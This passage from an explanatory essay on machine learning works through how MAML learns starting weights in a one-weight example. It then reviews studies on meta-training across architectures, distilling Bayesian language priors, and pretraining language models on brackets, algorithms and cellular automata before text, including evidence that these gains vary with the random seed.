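The outer loop thus reduces the error after learning, which can lead to different weights from reducing the error before it. A network with one weight $w$ and output $wx$ is enough to show this. In task A, input 1 should give 1, so the correct weight is 1 and the error is $(w-1)^2$. In task B, input 2 should give 12, so the correct weight is 6 and the error is $4(w-6)^2$. For simplicity, both loops use the same example. Let $w$ start at 4, with an inner step size of 0.1:

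- In task A the gradient is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, so the inner step moves the weight to 3.4 and leaves an error of 5.76.
- In task B the gradient is 8 × (4 − 6) = −16, so the inner step moves the weight to 5.6 and leaves an error of 0.64.

An inner step shrinks the distance to the correct weight to 80% in task A and to 20% in task B. The total error after learning is therefore

$$0.64\,(w-1)^2+0.16\,(w-6)^2.$$

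At $w=4$, the total error after one inner step on each task is 6.40, and its gradient is 3.84 − 0.64 = 3.2. An outer step of size 0.25 moves the starting weight to 4 − 0.25 × 3.2 = 3.2, which lowers that error to 4.35. Further outer steps move the weight toward $w=2$.

Ordinary training on both tasks together would end at $w=5$, where the total error before any inner step is 20, compared with 65 at $w=2$. After one inner step on each task, starting at 2 gives the lower total error, 3.2 compared with 10.4 for starting at 5. MAML puts the starting weight close to the best weight for task A because a single step on task B covers most of the distance to the best weight for B.

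### Four architectures with the same meta-training

If starting weights can hold a bias, differences between architectures should shrink once each has suitable starting weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested this with 430 models, spanning fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. In 2020, McCoy, Grant and colleagues had already used meta-learning within one architecture to cut the number of examples needed for learning a new linguistic rule, from about 20,000 to 100.

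After meta-training, each network took a single inner step on every new task, while networks with random starting weights took up to 200 steps.

The first task was to learn a concept, such as "red and small", from a few of 16 objects with four yes-or-no features. The networks received the objects either as pictures or as strings of four bits. With ten labelled objects, networks with random starting weights reached accuracies between 77.5% and 85.9%, depending on the architecture and the form of the input. Meta-trained networks reached between 93.5% and 94.7%. The range is narrower partly because all the scores are closer to 100%, but the relative difference in mistakes also shrank. The worst combination of architecture and input made 1.6 times as many mistakes as the best with random starting weights, and 1.2 times as many after meta-training.

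In the second task, a network was given noisy examples of numbers' remainders after division by an unknown $m$ and had to predict the remainders for other numbers. Meta-training used odd values of $m$ up to 40, and the test used even ones. With 20 examples, the average squared error after ten steps ranged from 5.3 to 35.4 for randomly started networks and from 0.9 to 2.5 for meta-trained ones. For the odd values used in meta-training, the gap between architectures shrank in absolute terms but grew as a ratio, from about 9 to 18. Performance dropped when meta-training covered only values up to 20 and the test covered 21 to 40, and Bencomo and colleagues describe this drop as catastrophic.

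The third task, Omniglot, is the most relevant to the question of convolution. A network is given five handwritten copies of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and must classify further copies. Random guessing gives 5% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on alphabets left out of meta-training.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps (%) | Meta-trained on all 30 alphabets (%) | On European alphabets only (%) | On ancient alphabets only (%) |
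|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

With random starting weights, the convolutional network led the transformer by 61.7 points. Meta-training on all the alphabets cut the lead to 5.3 points, but meta-training on only the ancient ones left it at 34.4. The ancient set had twelve alphabets and the European set only five, so the number of alphabets does not explain the difference. Starting weights can therefore replace most of what convolution contributes, at least in a transformer, when the new characters resemble those from meta-training. When the new characters are different, the transformer loses much of its accuracy, while the convolutional network keeps most of its own. Wang found the same pattern with rotations, where an ordinary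 network did badly on orientations missing from its training data.

The comparison slightly overstates the role of the starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues used Meta-SGD, an extension of MAML whose outer loop also learns a separate step size for every weight, so some of the bias may be in the learning rule.

### Distilling a prior over languages

A designer can choose which bias the starting weights acquire by choosing the distribution of tasks used in the outer loop. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this for language. They began with a Bayesian model that, before seeing any data, assigns a probability to every formal language it can describe. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as ab, abab, ababab and so on. They sampled languages from the model and used each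 one as a task for MAML. The outer loop then found starting weights from which a network quickly learns the kinds of language to which the Bayesian model assigns high probability.

The resulting network learned formal patterns from a few examples, about as well as an earlier Bayesian learner and much better than a standard network. It also learned aspects of English syntax from ordinary text, a task for which Bayesian models of this kind are usually too restrictive.

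*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the network has acquired a prior, because MAML gives it a favourable start but does not change the error that training reduces. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 2, and one observation points to 6. If a Bayesian learner's prior is centred on 2 and counts as much as the observation, the learner settles on 4. Gradient descent from 2 passes through 4 and continues to 6 unless training is stopped early. The comment reports that the distilled network overfits and generalises poorly to unseen data, unlike genuine Bayesian learners.

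Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, also found no sign that meta-training on formal languages teaches a network to prefer simple languages. They found evidence that it leaves reusable mechanisms in the network, such as counters. For example, learning to count helps a network with a language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and counting is useful elsewhere. They also found that meta-training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000.

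### Brackets, sorting and automata before text

If one language can be enough, the outer loop may be unnecessary. A simpler method is to train a language model on artificial strings by ordinary next-token prediction, and then train it on text.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of matching brackets before training them on text. In one language the brackets must nest, as in ([{}]). In another they may cross, as in ([{])}, so a network can check a string by keeping one counter for each type of bracket. The crossing brackets worked best. After about 30 million tokens of them, a model with a billion weights needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match the loss that an identical model reached with 1.63 billion tokens of text, a third fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. In smaller models, too long a bracket phase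 raised the later loss on text. Strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, did not help at any length.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (*Procedural Pretraining*, 2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. Models with 124 million weights then reached the usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the mathematics. For web text, 2.1 million tokens of algorithmic data replaced almost 300 million tokens of text. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights also improved.

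The largest models in this line of work have 3 billion weights and come from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). The training sequences show a 12-by-12 grid of cells in ten colours, where a small random network sets each cell's next colour from its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Every sequence uses a different random network, so the language model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the grids before it. After training on 164 million tokens of these sequences, models reached the usual loss on text up to 1.6 times as fast, using about 37% fewer tokens.

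Which automata worked best depended on the data used in later training. For web text, which standard software compresses to 60–70% of its size, the best were automata whose output compresses to more than 50%. For computer code, which compresses to about 32%, the best were those whose output compresses to 30–40%. This fits the earlier finding that networks do well when the level of complexity they are biased towards suits the task.

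Starting weights can have benefits that loss on text does not measure. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models to track a stack, a list from which the newest item is always removed first. They then trained the models on text, and then on questions that require several facts. On one set of these questions, models with 135 million weights scored 3.9 points higher than models that skipped the stack phase, although their loss on text was about the same. The gains came on questions where each step depends on the one before, with no consistent gain on questions that compare separate facts.

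### More than a head start

Several controls address the possibility that any first phase would give later training a head start, either by adding training or by bringing the weights to a convenient size.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any first phase helps | Random strings (Hu and colleagues) | Worse than no first phase |
| The model simply trains for longer | An equally long first phase on text (Hu and colleagues) | Less useful than brackets |
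| The model simply trains for longer | A first phase on 1.6 billion tokens of text (Lee and colleagues) | Less useful than 164 million tokens of automata |
| The frequencies of symbols matter, not the rule | Strings that match the brackets' three-symbol frequencies (Hu and colleagues) | Less useful than brackets |
| The frequencies of symbols matter, not the rule | Algorithmic sequences in shuffled order (Jiang and colleagues) | No gain |
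| The weights have a better size | Trained weights shuffled within each tensor (block of weights) (Shinnick and colleagues) | A small part of the gain |
| The weights have a better size | Random weights with matching statistics (Lee and colleagues) | About 4% of the gain |

Some of these tests used small artificial tasks, but the last one used text. The model's perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it equally uncertain, was 17.83 when it started from ordinary weights, 17.77 from weights with matching statistics, and 16.32 from the trained weights.

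Shinnick and colleagues added a closer control by replacing the stack with a queue, in which each removal takes the oldest item. The inputs are identical, but the final contents can differ. If a sequence adds A, adds B, removes an item and adds C, a stack ends with A and C, while a queue ends with B and C. Models that began with the queue did about as well on text but answered the questions less well than models with random starting weights. The stack phase helped most when it came first, less when it came in the middle of the text training, and not at all when it came afterward.

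The first phase therefore transfers something specific, and one candidate is a mechanism for using context. Lee and colleagues counted attention units that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it, and found 22 times as many after training on automata as in random networks. Resetting the attention weights also removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. Jiang and colleagues also found that the attention weights carried the most benefit for pure code, but for natural language the fully connected layers between the attention layers carried more. The two groups used different artificial data, which may explain the disagreement.

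This stores a bias compactly, because a short data generator, the training code and a random seed are enough to recreate the starting weights. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a formula for good starting weights might eventually replace the first phase.

### Gains that vary with the random seed

The savings are less dependable than the headline figures make them look. Hu and colleagues' result for a model with a billion weights came from one run on fewer than two tokens of text per weight, although about 20 is commonly recommended. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages with two tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

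Riazhskykh and colleagues tested 48 combinations with their smallest models. Of these, 20 gave a gain with all three seeds, 6 gave a loss with all three, and 22 gave mixed results. English had by far the best results, with consistent gains in seven of eight combinations. One tokeniser gave consistent gains in 15 of 24 combinations and the other in only 5. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and the second tokeniser splits numbers into digits, which may have obscured the matching pairs.

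These models were also trained on at most a few tokens of text per weight, so the results may be weak evidence about longer training. Lee and colleagues trained their 3-billion-weight model on 98 billion tokens, and its lead in speed grew during training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained first on derivations in formal logic and found that their effect on the differences between layers lasted through 100 billion tokens of text. Even so, the largest of these models has about a thousandth as many weights as Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

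### Learning a bias requires a bias

Training can produce a useful bias, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no amount of experience can supply all of it without some assumptions at the start. Their proof applies the counting argument from the first section to a sequence of problems.

Suppose each problem, once solved, reveals a complete function from $n$ inputs to $k$ outputs. There are $k^n$ such functions, so each can have a number. A sequence of $N$ problems is then itself a function, which takes a position in the sequence and returns the number of the function found there. After $m$ problems, $k^{(N-m)n}$ sequences are still possible, and each of the $k^n$ functions comes next in exactly

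$$k^{(N-m-1)n}$$

of them. For example, there are 16 yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs. If the first three of five problems all had the answer "copy the first input", 256 continuations remain. The fourth problem has that answer again in 16 of them, and the opposite answer in another 16.

The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute one function, and that survive a day only if they return the number they receive. If the original population contains all functions equally often, the survivors of the first few days do no better than chance on a new number. They would do better if simple functions were more common from the start, as they might be among creatures made of simple molecular circuits.

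MAML's outer loop also has a bias, which includes the architecture, gradient descent and the assumption that one set of starting weights suits all the tasks. In the one-weight example, it produced a starting weight of 2 for tasks with correct weights of 1 and 6. A new task with a correct weight of −10 would be harder to learn from 2 than from 0.

The theorem weights all sequences of problems equally, so it does not imply that a learned bias will fail on real problems. Many of the experiments above found that a learned bias helped. But an engineer needs some reason beyond past success to expect the next problem to resemble the earlier ones, such as the physics behind the rotational symmetry of molecules.

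Nobody knows the right restriction to build in for text, but a first phase of training on artificial data is easy to try. Lee and colleagues could generate all their artificial data on an ordinary processor within minutes. A fair trial needs several random seeds, and it needs tests of particular skills as well as loss, because loss alone would not have shown the benefit of the stack task.
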